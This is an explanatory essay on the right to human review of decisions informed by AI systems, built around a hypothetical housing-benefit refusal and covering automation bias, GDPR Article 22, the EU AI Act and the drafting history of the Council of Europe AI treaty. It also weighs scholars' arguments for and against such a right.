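# The right to human review of decisions informed by AI, and what counts as meaningful human involvement

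## How people and AI systems share decisions

Councils, banks, employers and immigration offices often give the person deciding someone's case a score, ranking, prediction or recommended answer from an AI system. The official or employee who makes the original decision is the first decision-maker. In human review, a person with the power to change that decision re-examines it. Proposals for a right to human review mostly concern adverse decisions, which refuse, remove or reduce something a person sought or had. The hardest cases are those where an official signed the decision but an AI system had some part in it.

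### One refused claim, four versions

In a hypothetical case, a tenant in England applies for housing benefit, which local councils pay to help people on low incomes with their rent. Software at the council compares her details with those of earlier claimants and gives her claim a risk score of 82 out of 100. A high score means her details are more likely than most to be wrong or out of date. An officer sees the score and refuses the claim.

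In the automatic version, there is no officer. The council has set the software to refuse every claim that scores above 80, and a refusal letter goes out. The software's output becomes the decision without a person judging the claim. Lawyers call this a solely automated decision, a term that also covers decisions where human involvement was too slight to count in law.

In the one-click version of human review, the software has already filled in "refuse" when an officer opens a claim, and the officer presses a button to confirm. Lawyers for a claimant named Roberts described something close to this at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the UK's benefits ministry. According to a January 2025 Guardian report, *DWP program that automatically approves landlord benefit deduction requests ruled unlawful*, a computer program directed officials to approve landlords' requests for deductions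 from tenants' benefits. The program followed fixed rules and did not use AI, but the officials were in much the same position as the officer confirming a refusal.

In the weighed version, the officer reads the score together with the payslips, tenancy agreement and bank statements, and may ring the tenant about a gap in her earnings. He then refuses, partly because of the score of 82 and partly because of what he found. If the score influenced him considerably, the system substantially informed the decision, even though he made it.

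In the queue version, the score only moves the claim to the top of the pile. The officer then decides based on the file alone.

The DWP runs a real system that resembles the queue version, though it covers people who already receive the benefit. Since March 2020 councils have had a monthly file with a risk score for every live housing-benefit claim. The model behind it estimates the probability that a claimant's circumstances have changed, which is a different thing from fraud. At first the score settled whose claim a council had to check. DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative* (2020) obliged councils to re-examine the 400,000 highest-scoring claims in the country, after a pilot with 16 councils in which 64% of high-risk cases led to a change in entitlement, against 22% of medium-risk ones. The current circular, DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy initiative for the financial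 year ending March 2027* (2026), leaves councils free to ignore the score order and use local knowledge. Officers must in any case go through all the details and evidence on the claim. (The DWP calls this a "full case review". It is a fresh check of a claim, and comes before any adverse decision, so it is not human review in the sense used here.)

A score that only sorts cases can still burden people. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained DWP data on the scheme's first three years and reported in *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) that only about one in three of the people checked were receiving the wrong amount. The rest had to prove their circumstances again although their payments were correct. In a separate account of risk scoring in housing benefit, the group describes councils accepting copies of documents from low-scoring claimants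 but demanding originals from high-scoring ones, sometimes with follow-up calls and home visits.

Neither finding proves that a score changed the final decision in any given case. But an officer who searches one file more thoroughly than another will tend to find more in it. That was part of the complaint against a tool that the UK Home Office used between 2015 and 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. The Home Office replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them" (Palmiotto, 2024, *When Is a Decision Automated?*). It withdrew the tool before a court could hear the case.

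One office can use several of these versions on the same day. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives a recruitment example in *Meaningful human involvement*. A manager studies the candidates whom a tool has marked green, but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. In the ICO's view, the rejections are solely automated decisions, although a person has judged the green candidates. Binns and Veale, in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, raise the same difficulty for any process that mixes manual and automated stages. The split can also favour people who are refused. Palmiotto reports that Norway's immigration directorate automates only the approval of certain residence and citizenship applications and sends the rest to a caseworker.

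### Where a person can enter

A person can enter the process before the output, between the output and the decision, or after the decision.

People build the system and set its limits before it produces any output. Someone chose which facts raise the tenant's score, and someone at the council picked 80 as the cut-off. They could also have told the software to stop and call an officer whenever a claimant's declared income conflicts with the records. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), recommends this design for welfare systems. These choices affect every claimant at once, but they do not count as involvement in the tenant's own decision. The ICO takes the same view of hiring tools, because the design phase ends long before anyone knows who the candidates will be.

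In the one-click and weighed versions of the tenant's case, an officer stands between the system's output and the decision. The EDPS treats supervision of a running system as the kind that can matter most, because a person can still step in before an output does harm. In its 2020 White Paper on AI, the European Commission gave an example almost the same as the tenant's case, the refusal of a social security application, as a decision that only a human may take. For the refusal of a credit card, the Commission accepted that a system could act at once, provided that a human could review the result afterwards. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) sets out these examples in a table and labels the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human out of the loop".

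A reviewer can re-examine a decision before it takes effect, but often does so only afterwards, and the tenant's rent falls due in the meantime. The claimant in the Roberts case faced this problem. According to the High Court's later summary in *Shakoor v The Secretary of State for Work & Pensions*, the DWP decided on his landlord's request, notified him, and offered a review and a reconsideration. He went to court because nobody had let him respond before the decision took effect, and the judge criticised the department's guidance and practice. The Guardian reported that officials spent three months on his formal appeal and rejected it, then reversed themselves within days of learning that he was taking legal action. Even when a review is formally available, it may be slow, and outside pressure may influence its result.

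### Involvement, oversight, review and appeal

Writers on this subject use "human intervention" loosely. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines it as mediation of an algorithm's output by someone with the competence and authority to change it. That could describe either the officer or the reviewer. The Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) covers intervention as part of making a decision, and separately mentions the intervention a person can demand after an automated decision has been made. Four narrower words avoid this confusion.

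| Term | What the human does | In the tenant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement | Takes part in making one decision | The officer reads the file and the score before he refuses |
| Oversight | Supervises how a system runs, and can step in | A manager notices that refusals doubled after a software update and switches the tool off |
| Review | Re-examines one decision, with power to change it | Another officer at the council looks at the refusal again |
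| Appeal | Rules on the decision from outside the organisation | A tribunal judge hears the tenant's case |

Even when oversight works well, the tenant can get a wrong answer, because the manager watches patterns and may never open her file. A review may correct her case without anyone noticing that the software has made the same mistake in hundreds of others.

Regulations from 2001 already give housing benefit claimants both review and appeal, whether or not the officer saw a score. In England, according to the housing charity Shelter's *Housing benefit reconsiderations and appeals*, last updated in 2021, a tenant can either ask the council to reconsider or appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which is independent of the council and makes binding decisions. A council that receives an appeal must first reconsider the decision, unless it has already done so, and passes the case to the tribunal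 only if it does not change the decision in the tenant's favour. In Wales, Merthyr Tydfil Council's *Housing Benefit Appeals* promises claimants that a different officer will do the reconsidering. A job applicant whom a recruiter rejects because of a score usually has no comparable routes, so a new right to human review would add far more in some fields than in others.

### Rights, duties and who must act first

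Much of the law on human oversight consists of duties, which bind the council or its software supplier even if no claimant complains, rather than rights that a tenant can choose to use. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them and disregard, override or reverse their outputs. The article doesn't entitle a refused claimant to have her file reopened. Article 86 does give individuals a right. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025) describes it as a right to an explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. That explanation would tell the claimant more about the refusal without overturning it.

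Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains both forms, though its wording is ambiguous. It gives a person the right "not to be subject to" a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. EU regulators and most scholars read this as a general prohibition, which would require the council to involve a human in the decision without waiting for anyone to ask. A minority read it as a right to object, which would let the council carry on until the tenant objects. The article allows exceptions, and in two of them, contract and consent, the person can demand human intervention afterwards and contest the result. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) points out that this right to contest covers only solely automated decisions, so the tenant in the weighed version cannot use it.

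The UK has moved towards human review on request. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a reform that now lets organisations make most solely automated decisions by default if they provide safeguards. They must tell people about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

Who benefits from human review depends in practice on who has to start it. If the tenant does, she needs to understand the letter, suspect a mistake and write to the council, normally within one month, or up to 13 months in special circumstances. Some people with good cases will miss the deadline, perhaps because of the same troubles that made them apply. A duty on the council to involve an officer covers those people too, but claimants cannot see whether the council has complied. Lazcoz and de Hert note that the GDPR gives people no right to learn about, or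 speak to, the human whose involvement keeps a decision from being solely automated.

### The dispute

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can affect an officer who has full authority to disagree, because the score seems more expert than his own judgment or because he fears being blamed if he overrides it and it turns out to be right.

The EDPS concludes that where a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. The weighed version can therefore become the one-click version with no change in the council's written procedure. The EDPS's example is a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. That alone does not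 prove automation bias, because an officer who checks a score carefully and agrees with it leaves the same record as one who never checked.

People therefore dispute whether the tenant needs a right to have another person review the decision if a person already took part in it. They also dispute how anyone would know that the first person's part was real.

Those who doubt the need can say that the officer has already done what a reviewer would do, and that careful human attention is expensive. The DWP's 2020 funding for each full check of a housing-benefit claim assumed 57 minutes of work, and the rate for 2026–27 is £30.13. Those who want the right can answer that the tenant cannot tell which version she was in, because her refusal letter could be the same in all four. The decision may even be harder to challenge when an officer had the last word, because, as *Counterfactual Explanations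 and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) observes, she must then find out both what the system recommended and how he used the recommendation.

An organisation's own account of how it makes decisions may be unreliable. Most of the employers the ICO questioned about automated recruitment tools believed the tools merely supported their managers' decisions, but the evidence the regulator saw indicated that the employers were using them to make solely automated decisions.

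## The right to human review proposed in the Council of Europe's AI treaty

The tenant whose officer weighed the score of 82 against her payslips cannot use Article 22 of the GDPR, because a person made the decision. Early drafts of the Council of Europe's AI treaty would have helped people in her position by requiring every state that joined to provide a right to human review wherever an AI system made or "substantially" informed a decision. The final 2024 treaty does not include this right.

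The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is a treaty of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union. The Council's 46 member states answer to the European Court of Human Rights. According to the Explanatory Report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part in the negotiations as observers. The EU also took part.

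### The right in the early drafts

In December 2021 a preparatory committee adopted a list of what an AI treaty should contain. Paragraph 34 of that list, the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), called for a "mandatory right to human review of decisions taken or informed by an AI system". It also proposed that public authorities have a duty to organise adequate human review of processes that AI informs or supports, and to tell people what part the system played. The tenant could have invoked this right, and the local council would have had to fulfil its duty even if she never wrote in.

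The word "informed" was unqualified, so a score that played only a small part in the officer's thinking might have been enough to trigger the right to review. But the recommendation covered only the public sector, so a job applicant rejected by a private firm could not have relied on it. It also made an exception for "competing legitimate overriding grounds", which paragraph 34 does not define.

The chair of the committee that negotiated the treaty turned this recommendation into a draft article. Article 7(2) of the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) required states to ensure that people learn when a system "substantially informs or takes" a decision about them and have a right to human review of it. The draft applied to private companies as well as public bodies, so it would have covered the job applicant. The new word "substantially"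 excluded decisions in which the system played only a small part. The article covered decisions affecting "legal rights and interests" as well as human rights, which plainly includes a claim to housing benefit. A separate paragraph let people, where appropriate, deal with a human in addition to or instead of an AI system.

The article did not specify who the reviewer should be, how long a review could take, or whether the decision would stand in the meantime. Under Article 7(5), domestic law would have governed how people exercised the right and on what grounds, so a state could have narrowed the right by limiting those grounds. Article 8 would also have let states restrict it for reasons ranging from national security to the economic well-being of the country.

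The secretariat gathered written comments from governments, companies and campaign groups in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Japan, the only observer state to contribute, listed Article 7(2) with fifteen other provisions that it found "too ambitious" and whose feasibility it doubted. It gave no reason specific to human review.

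By contrast, the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, objected that Article 7(5) made domestic law look like the only source of the rules, when such rights come from international human rights law, and that Article 8 allowed too many restrictions. Its proposed amendments did not change the right itself. Microsoft supported the broad direction of the draft and asked for it to include raising public officials' awareness of automation bias.

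The chair changed both disputed clauses in January 2023, in the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Article 20(1) kept the right for decisions that a system "substantially informs or takes", but dropped the reference to legal rights and interests. The tenant would now have had to show that the refusal affected a human right, perhaps respect for her home, and not just her entitlement under the benefit rules. Article 21 allowed restrictions only where the law provided for them and where they were necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The Commission of Jurists had asked for compulsory conditions of this kind. But the article also replaced the long list of permitted reasons with a single, more open one, "a legitimate public interest".

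The Zero Draft is subtitled "Proposal by the Chair". The chair prepared the Revised Zero Draft, with the secretariat's support, as a basis for drafting, according to the disclaimer on its cover. Neither draft shows that the negotiating states ever agreed that people should have a right to human review.

### How the wording disappeared

After the committee's first reading of the revised draft, the chair circulated the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 7 July. Article 14(1) replaced the right to human review with a requirement for "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" in accordance with the applicable domestic and international law. The article still applied in nearly the same circumstances, where a system substantially informed or took a decision, but it no longer clearly specified what the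 affected person would receive. A state with an independent tribunal could claim to comply, and a state that offered only a written complaints procedure could try to make the same claim.

The article has an asterisk beside it, which the cover note uses to mark proposals by the chair that the committee had not yet discussed. The right was therefore removed in a document from the chair, after states had gone through the draft that contained it. The published record does not show which states, if any, had asked for the change.

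Other edits in the same document suggest a wider retreat from individual rights. The titles of both earlier drafts had "Framework" in square brackets, which usually mark unsettled wording in treaty drafts, and the July version removed the brackets. Article 1 referred to "principles, rules and rights" in the January draft but to "principles and obligations" in the July version.

Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, explains that an ordinary convention can give rights to individuals and impose concrete obligations, whereas a framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves states considerable freedom in applying them. A 2020 feasibility study listed arguments for a framework convention: detailed rules might be premature, more states would be willing to join, and rigid regulation might obstruct innovation.

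On this account, the right to human review could have been left out without anyone specifically opposing it, because framework treaties tend to omit such clauses. This only partly explains the omission, since the July draft still gave people a right to know that they were dealing with an AI system and still provided for a human alternative where appropriate.

The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 18 December 2023, no longer contained that alternative but again included the words "human review". The draft set out the results of the second reading. Article 15(1) began "Recognising the importance of human review / [oversight]" and then required effective safeguards, as before. An opening of this kind gives a reason for the duty that follows but does not add to what a state must do.

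*Human oversight as a procedural safeguard* (2026), by the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso, is the fullest account of this drafting history. It describes the whole phrase as bracketed, but the published draft brackets only "oversight". States were therefore somewhat closer to agreeing on the mention of human review than Amoroso suggests, although they still held reservations on every provision.

Drafters removed the phrase at the third reading. Article 15(1) of the final treaty, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, requires effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights where an AI system significantly impacts upon the enjoyment of human rights. It mentions neither human review nor human oversight. The trigger also changed, from whether a system took or informed a decision to how much the system affects people's rights.

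Article 14, on remedies, still uses the older trigger. It requires states to give people enough information to contest decisions that a system made or "substantially informed", and a way to complain to a competent authority. The tenant could use such information in an appeal, but Article 14 does not require a human to review her claim. The treaty also covers the job applicant less directly than the early drafts did. Stoyanova finds that the negotiators ultimately chose to regulate private actors only indirectly, and counts this among the ways they lowered the level of protection.

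The six texts compare as follows.

| Text | When it applies | What the affected person gets |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021, paragraph 34 | An AI system takes or informs a public-sector decision | A mandatory right to human review, unless overriding grounds exclude it |
| June 2022, Article 7(2) | A system substantially informs or takes a decision affecting human rights, legal rights or interests | Notice and a right to human review, within domestic law and a list of permitted restrictions |
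| January 2023, Article 20(1) | A system substantially informs or takes a decision affecting human rights | A right to human review, open only to necessary and proportionate restrictions |
| July 2023, Article 14 | Almost the same | Effective safeguards and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human |
| December 2023, Article 15(1) | Almost the same, but in brackets | Effective safeguards, with the importance of human review as a stated reason |
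| Final text, Article 15(1) | A system significantly impacts upon the enjoyment of human rights | Effective safeguards |

### Calls to restore the right, and reports of who opposed it

Amoroso reports that two Council of Europe bodies called for human review while it could still be restored to the treaty. On 13 March 2024, the Commissioner for Human Rights, an official who monitors rights across the member states, called for an "explicit safeguard" of the right to human review of automated decisions. The negotiators finalised their text that month, according to the timeline in Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, and did not include such a safeguard. On 18 April, the Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, unanimously adopted Opinion 303. In paragraph 9.6, the Assembly urged the Committee of Ministers, the governments' decision-making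 body, to add a reference to human review to Article 15(1). The ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May without adding the reference.

The requests differed. Read narrowly, "automated decisions" excludes the tenant, because an officer weighed the score in her case. A reference in Article 15(1) would have applied wherever a system significantly affected human rights, including cases where an official made the final decision. But a reference is weaker than a right, and its value to the tenant would have depended on the wording.

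It is hard to establish why the negotiators refused, because the plenary papers give no insight into individual states' positions, as Stoyanova found, and the smaller drafting group worked in confidence. From June to December 2023, when the right and then the human alternative disappeared from the draft, the group met informally to look for solutions to outstanding issues. The Explanatory Report emphasises that 68 representatives of civil society and industry followed the committee's work as observers. Amoroso nevertheless calls the closed drafting group a departure from the Council of Europe's usual practice and notes that it drew strong criticism.

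The claim that the United States was responsible rests on press reporting. Amoroso cites a 2024 article from the news site Euractiv for the statement that Washington "reportedly opposed any binding language on human involvement in AI decision-making". He also reports critics' view that European governments gave up strong wording to win signatures from the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, so that they could present the treaty as the first global one on AI.

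The story fits the direction of the edits and a goal that dates from the beginning, since the December 2021 paper recommended drafting the treaty so that outside states could join. But it is an account of confidential talks, and it appeared after July 2023, by which time the right had already been removed, so it is better evidence about the final deletions than about the first. The United States sent no comments for the 2022 compilation, so Japan's brief complaint is the only objection there from an observer state.

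### What the Explanatory Report puts back

The Explanatory Report still mentions human review in its article-by-article commentary on the treaty, but its opening lines warn that it is not "an instrument providing an authoritative interpretation" of the text.

Paragraph 101 treats "significantly affect" in Article 14 and "significantly impact" in Article 15 as thresholds. Systems with no significant effect on human rights fall outside the specific new obligations in these articles. Each state decides which systems meet the thresholds, in view of its human rights law and the circumstances. Paragraph 102 likewise leaves the meaning of "substantially informed" to each state. A government could decide that a score used only to order a council's queue has no significant impact, and Article 15 would then require nothing. That decision would be harder to justify for a score that leads to refusals,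 because the commentary on Article 1 lists the distribution of welfare benefits among the uses of AI that could lead to human rights violations.

Paragraph 103 limits the duty in Article 15 to keeping "existing" guarantees in human rights law available and effective when AI is involved. Housing benefit claimants in England can already ask for reconsideration and appeal to a tribunal, so Article 15 would mainly protect those rights. A rejected job applicant may have no existing guarantee for the article to preserve. The commentary on Article 1 makes clear that states can also comply by maintaining existing laws or through administrative measures.

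According to the next sentence, where a system substantially informs or takes decisions impacting on human rights, effective guarantees "should, for instance, include human oversight", including review of the decision by humans either beforehand or afterwards. The condition repeats the deleted article almost word for word, but the wording that follows is much weaker, because treaties impose duties with "shall", while "should" only recommends. "For instance" also makes human oversight just one example of an effective safeguard, so a state that relied on something else, such as independent testing and full written explanations, would still be consistent with the paragraph.

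For the tenant, it matters most whether review comes before or after the decision. Amoroso understands prior review as the power to approve a system's recommendation before it takes effect. An officer who is free to disregard the score has that power, so the council could argue that the officer who refused her already provided the human oversight that paragraph 103 recommends. Article 20(1) of the January 2023 draft would have been harder to satisfy in this way, because it gave a right to review of the decision that the system had informed, and an officer can hardly count as reviewing his own decision while making it.

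Paragraph 103 adds that, where appropriate, the people who carry out oversight should have "the necessary competence, training and authority". An officer who may only confirm a prefilled refusal lacks that authority. The wording is almost the same as in Recital 73 of the EU's AI Act, which Amoroso attributes to the overlap between the two negotiations. He also notes that both texts omit the organisation around the officer, including its deadlines and its treatment of staff who disagree with the system.

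Article 8 of the treaty requires states to provide for "oversight", which here refers broadly to supervision of AI by institutions, for example through audits or review boards. It does not give an individual claimant anyone to turn to about the refusal of her own claim.

### Whether states have a duty anyway

Amoroso accepts that the treaty's text alone creates no duty of human oversight, but argues that states may still have one. He bases this argument on how the treaty should be interpreted and on human rights law in general.

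The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets the rules for interpreting treaties. Article 31 starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. Article 32 allows supplementary means, such as preparatory papers, to confirm that meaning or to settle it where it is ambiguous or obscure. An explanatory report can be part of the context under Article 31, especially if government experts wrote it and no state objected. The AI treaty's explanatory report seems to qualify, but Amoroso places it under Article 32 because its drafters disclaimed any authoritative interpretation. He contrasts it with a 2018 protocol on data protection, whose explanatory report expressly forms part of the context. He finds Article 15 of the AI treaty vague enough to need supplementary help, and takes human oversight, from paragraph 103 of the report, as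 the prime example of a safeguard. He does not go as far as calling it a duty, because of the word "should".

The conclusion is right, but one step in the argument is weak. A document can be part of a treaty's context, and so deserve an interpreter's attention, without having the authority to settle what the treaty means. The disclaimer rules out only that authority, so it does not clearly place the report under Article 32. This makes little difference, because the report's recommendation would not become a requirement under either article.

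The drafts are a bigger difficulty for anyone who wants the text to require more. Stoyanova classes them as supplementary means of interpretation too, and they show that the negotiators had a proposed right to human review before them and left it out. Amoroso fairly stresses that the drafters consistently acknowledged the importance of human oversight, but they could do that and still refuse to make it compulsory. He also quotes the 2021 recommendation without its exceptions, which makes the starting point look firmer than it was.

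The second part of Amoroso's argument relies on positive obligations, which are states' duties to take active steps to protect people's rights. The European Court of Human Rights has consistently held that states must have effective regulation to minimise foreseeable risks to human rights. Amoroso reasons that a system that makes or substantially informs decisions about people's rights poses such a risk. He thinks human involvement reduces the risk because humans and machines fail in different ways, and that no technical safeguard can currently do the same job. He therefore concludes that states must require human oversight. He finds further support in Article 16 of the treaty, which obliges states to address the adverse impacts of AI adequately.

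The duty to regulate foreseeable risks is well established, but Amoroso says it has traditionally applied to hazardous industry and the environment. He cites no judgment that extends it to a refused benefit or a rejected job application. Stoyanova observes that human rights standards on AI are not yet precise. A court might also treat a wrong refusal differently from a factory explosion, because an appeal can often correct the refusal.

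Whether human involvement reduces violations is a question of fact. Amoroso cites research on how AI systems fail and asserts that a human can prevent or soften the consequences "in most cases", but he gives no figures for how often officials catch the failures. He also cites studies in which time constraints, deference to superiors and the tracking of human errors discouraged people from overriding a system. If those pressures are common, a law that merely puts an officer between the score and the decision would not meet the obligation he describes, because the state would also have to make sure that the officer could do the job.

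The argument that human oversight is compulsory, and not just useful, depends on the claim that it is irreplaceable, which is the argument's weakest step. Human rights law would require one particular measure only if no other could protect people as well. Amoroso compares human oversight with technical safeguards such as AI that checks itself, but not with independent audits or a ban on using a system for the decisions it handles badly. The claim also rests on his prediction that AI will lack the distinctive features of human judgement for the foreseeable future. If that proved wrong, the duty would weaken.

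If every step of Amoroso's argument holds, states have a duty to arrange human oversight. This duty is weaker than the right in the 2022 and January 2023 drafts, because a government could meet it by keeping a competent officer in charge of each decision, and the tenant could not demand that anyone review the decision afterwards. The duty would also come from human rights law rather than the treaty, since paragraph 13 of the Explanatory Report denies any intention to create new human rights obligations. That limits the reach of Amoroso's reasoning but does not undermine it. The United States, Canada and Japan are not subject to the European Court, so for them the argument would have to rest on the practice of other human rights bodies, which he discusses in one sentence.

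The treaty may have more influence in court than its wording suggests. The European Court regularly draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, and Stoyanova expects the AI treaty and human rights law to shape each other. Judges deciding whether a claimant had received a fair procedure could cite paragraph 103 as evidence of what the drafters considered an effective safeguard. A recommendation could thus contribute to a binding rule if a suitable case reached the court and the judges found the commentary persuasive.

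### Signatures and ratifications

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. When Stoyanova wrote in 2025, eleven member states had signed it, as had the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Uruguay and Israel. No state had ratified it, and signature alone does not bind a state to the treaty's obligations.

The treaty appeals to governments partly because of the freedom it leaves them. When North Macedonia signed, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, particularly welcomed the flexibility to adapt measures to national legal systems, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. An analysis of what ratification would require was to follow.

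In June 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU conclude the treaty, which is the EU's equivalent of ratifying it. By mid-March 2026 the European Parliament had backed this by 455 votes to 101, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*. A Ukrainian legal news report, SUD.UA's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*, adds that 74 members abstained and that the Council of the EU still had to give final approval. Even with that approval, the treaty would need at least three ratifications by Council of Europe states to enter into force. As of December 2026, neither the EU's conclusion of the treaty nor its entry into force is confirmed. The Council of Europe's Treaty Office publishes the current list of ratifications.

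If the EU joined the treaty, little would change for a person there whose claim an official has refused. Stoyanova notes that the Council of the EU's 2024 decision to sign provides for the treaty to be implemented only through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The proposed decision in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025) also has a clause on exclusive implementation. A claimant in an EU country would therefore still depend on the AI Act, the GDPR and national appeal procedures.

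## Arguments for and against a right to human review

Supporters of human review argue that it catches errors, treats people as individuals, respects their dignity and makes someone answerable for the outcome. They have mostly made these arguments about decisions that a system takes alone, and not all of the arguments apply as well to the tenant whose claim an officer refused after weighing the score of 82. If the officer judged her case properly, she has little reason to demand a second judgement in order to be treated as an individual. The argument that review catches errors depends on what a reviewer could add. The arguments that she should be heard and that someone should answer for the refusal are almost as strong as when a system decides alone.

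The American legal scholar Aziz Huq makes the fullest case against such a right in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which considers public bodies that use machine learning to hand out benefits or to decide whom to detain. He points out that no decision is entirely free of humans, because people design the system, choose its training data and keep it running. The right therefore means something only if it requires a human judgement after the system has classified a person, which makes it close to a right to human review.

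### Catching errors

Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one person took the trouble to look into it. Her case suggests this argument:

1. AI systems make mistakes about individuals that a person would notice.
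2. Human reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce.
3. No other safeguard would correct those mistakes as well.
4. Therefore, people should have a right to human review.

Amoroso supports the claim about mistakes by citing what AI researchers call the "semantic gap". In his view, AI systems detect statistical correlations without understanding what their inputs or outputs mean. They may misread the context, present invented facts as certain, or make serious errors after a tiny change in the data. He therefore holds that officials and machines fail in different ways, and that automation cannot replicate human judgement.

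That last claim is too strong for the general-purpose models of late 2026. They can read a tenant's payslips and letters, notice that two dates conflict, ask her about it and write a reasoned assessment, which is much of what a benefits officer does. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, predicted that the argument from machine error would "wear thin" as technology improved. But Amoroso's argument requires only that machines' mistakes differ from ours, not that machines lack understanding, and current models still invent facts and fail at things that people find easy. Many public bodies also use much simpler tools, such as risk scores, which cannot take account of a fact in the tenant's letter unless someone entered it in the data.

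Huq doubts that reviewers do more good than harm. They can overturn correct outputs as well as wrong ones, and he cites studies of probation officers whose overrides made predictions less accurate. His larger example is the US federal sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm. The guidelines were binding until the Supreme Court began freeing judges from them in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found wider racial disparities. The comparison is loose, because judges gained discretion over every sentence, whereas a reviewer re-examines a single disputed decision. Huq also concedes that disparities alone do not prove that an arrangement is flawed.

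Huq argues that limiting review to adverse decisions would not solve the problem, because people with bad cases, whom he calls the Elizabeth Taylors, would ask for it as well as people like Catherine Taylor. He expects wealth, knowledge or social class to predict who appeals, and he thinks reviewers have no easy way to tell honest claimants from dishonest ones. Each undeserving claimant who wins takes money that could have gone to someone in need. That loss is real, but its size depends on the dispute. For example, a council can check a payslip with an employer far more easily than a court can check a defendant's promise to behave.

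Huq also prefers fixing the system to correcting individual decisions. Better training data helps everyone in Taylor's position, while case-by-case correction may keep a poor system in use for longer. He accepts, though, that individual reviews might help diagnose a system's faults. Improving the system next year also won't help someone who needs to pay rent this month.

Amoroso's argument that a human adds something to a machine is weaker when an officer made the first decision, because a second officer who sees the same file and score may repeat the first one's mistake. Review is more promising if the first officer merely confirmed the score, or if the reviewer has information the first officer lacked, such as a corrected wage record. If officials often override accurate outputs and make worse decisions as a result, their decisions need checking too, though perhaps not by another official.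 Huq does not draw this conclusion, but his evidence supports it.

### Treating people as individuals

A tenant could get the right answer and still object that nobody considered her own circumstances. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls what she is missing individual justice, and argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide it. The argument can be set out in four steps:

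1. Justice requires someone to assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases.
2. A statistical system can only generalise from earlier cases.
3. A human can assess a case on its own merits.
4. Therefore, a person whose case no human has judged should be able to have a human review it.

Binns distinguishes individual justice from consistency and from non-discrimination. A scoring system could give the same score to all tenants with the same details, and favour no group, without accounting for what made one tenant's case unusual. Geddes (2022) raises a similar concern about courts in *The Death of the Legal Subject*. She argues that predictive algorithms draw their authority from patterns across a population, whereas the law's credibility has historically come from careful evaluation of the individual.

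One objection is that laws routinely generalise. Governments require everyone to wear a seat belt based on statistics about drivers in general, and Huq sees no reason why similar evidence should be unfit for a prediction about one person. Benefit rules also often list the relevant facts in advance, so a person's unusual circumstances may make no legal difference even if an officer hears about them.

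Someone must still find out whether those listed facts are true of this tenant, and one of Huq's own examples shows why statistics are a poor way to do it. His laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. If he believes the screen is blue while he is out of the room, he is relying on the odds. A friend who walks past and sees blue has better evidence, because she would have noticed if it were another colour. Huq, who takes this distinction from the philosopher Martin Smith, accepts that it can matter when officials establish what someone did, because penalties based on the odds alone do not deter anyone. But he thinks it does not matter for predictions, which were most of what governments used machine learning for in 2020.

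The council's refusal falls on the wrong side of that line. The tenant's score of 82 is only a prediction, but the refusal treats her details as actually wrong. If the council relied on the score alone, it used a prediction as a finding of fact about her income or household. Huq would add that deterrence is the state's concern, not hers. But she has her own interest in not losing her benefit because of how other tenants behaved.

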